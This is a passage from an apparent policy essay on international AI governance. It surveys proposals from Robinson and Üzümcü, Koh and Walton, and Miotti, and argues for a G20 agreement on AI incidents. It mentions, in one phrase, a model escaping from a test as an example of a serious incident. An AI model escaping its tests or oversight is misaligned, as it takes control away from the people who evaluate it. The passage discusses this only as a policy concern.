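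People outside government want very different agreements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, look to the institutions that control nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). The lawyers Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton call for urgent international legal work (Koh and Walton, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (Miotti, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

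A prohibition would be the hardest of these to agree on, because each major power would have to give up a possible military and economic advantage and trust the others to do the same. An incident agreement would require much less. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and Britain takes over the group's presidency for 2027. Prime Minister Burnham could start by asking all the members to accept a short definition of a serious incident, which would include a model escaping from a test, and to each name an official to take calls about such incidents.
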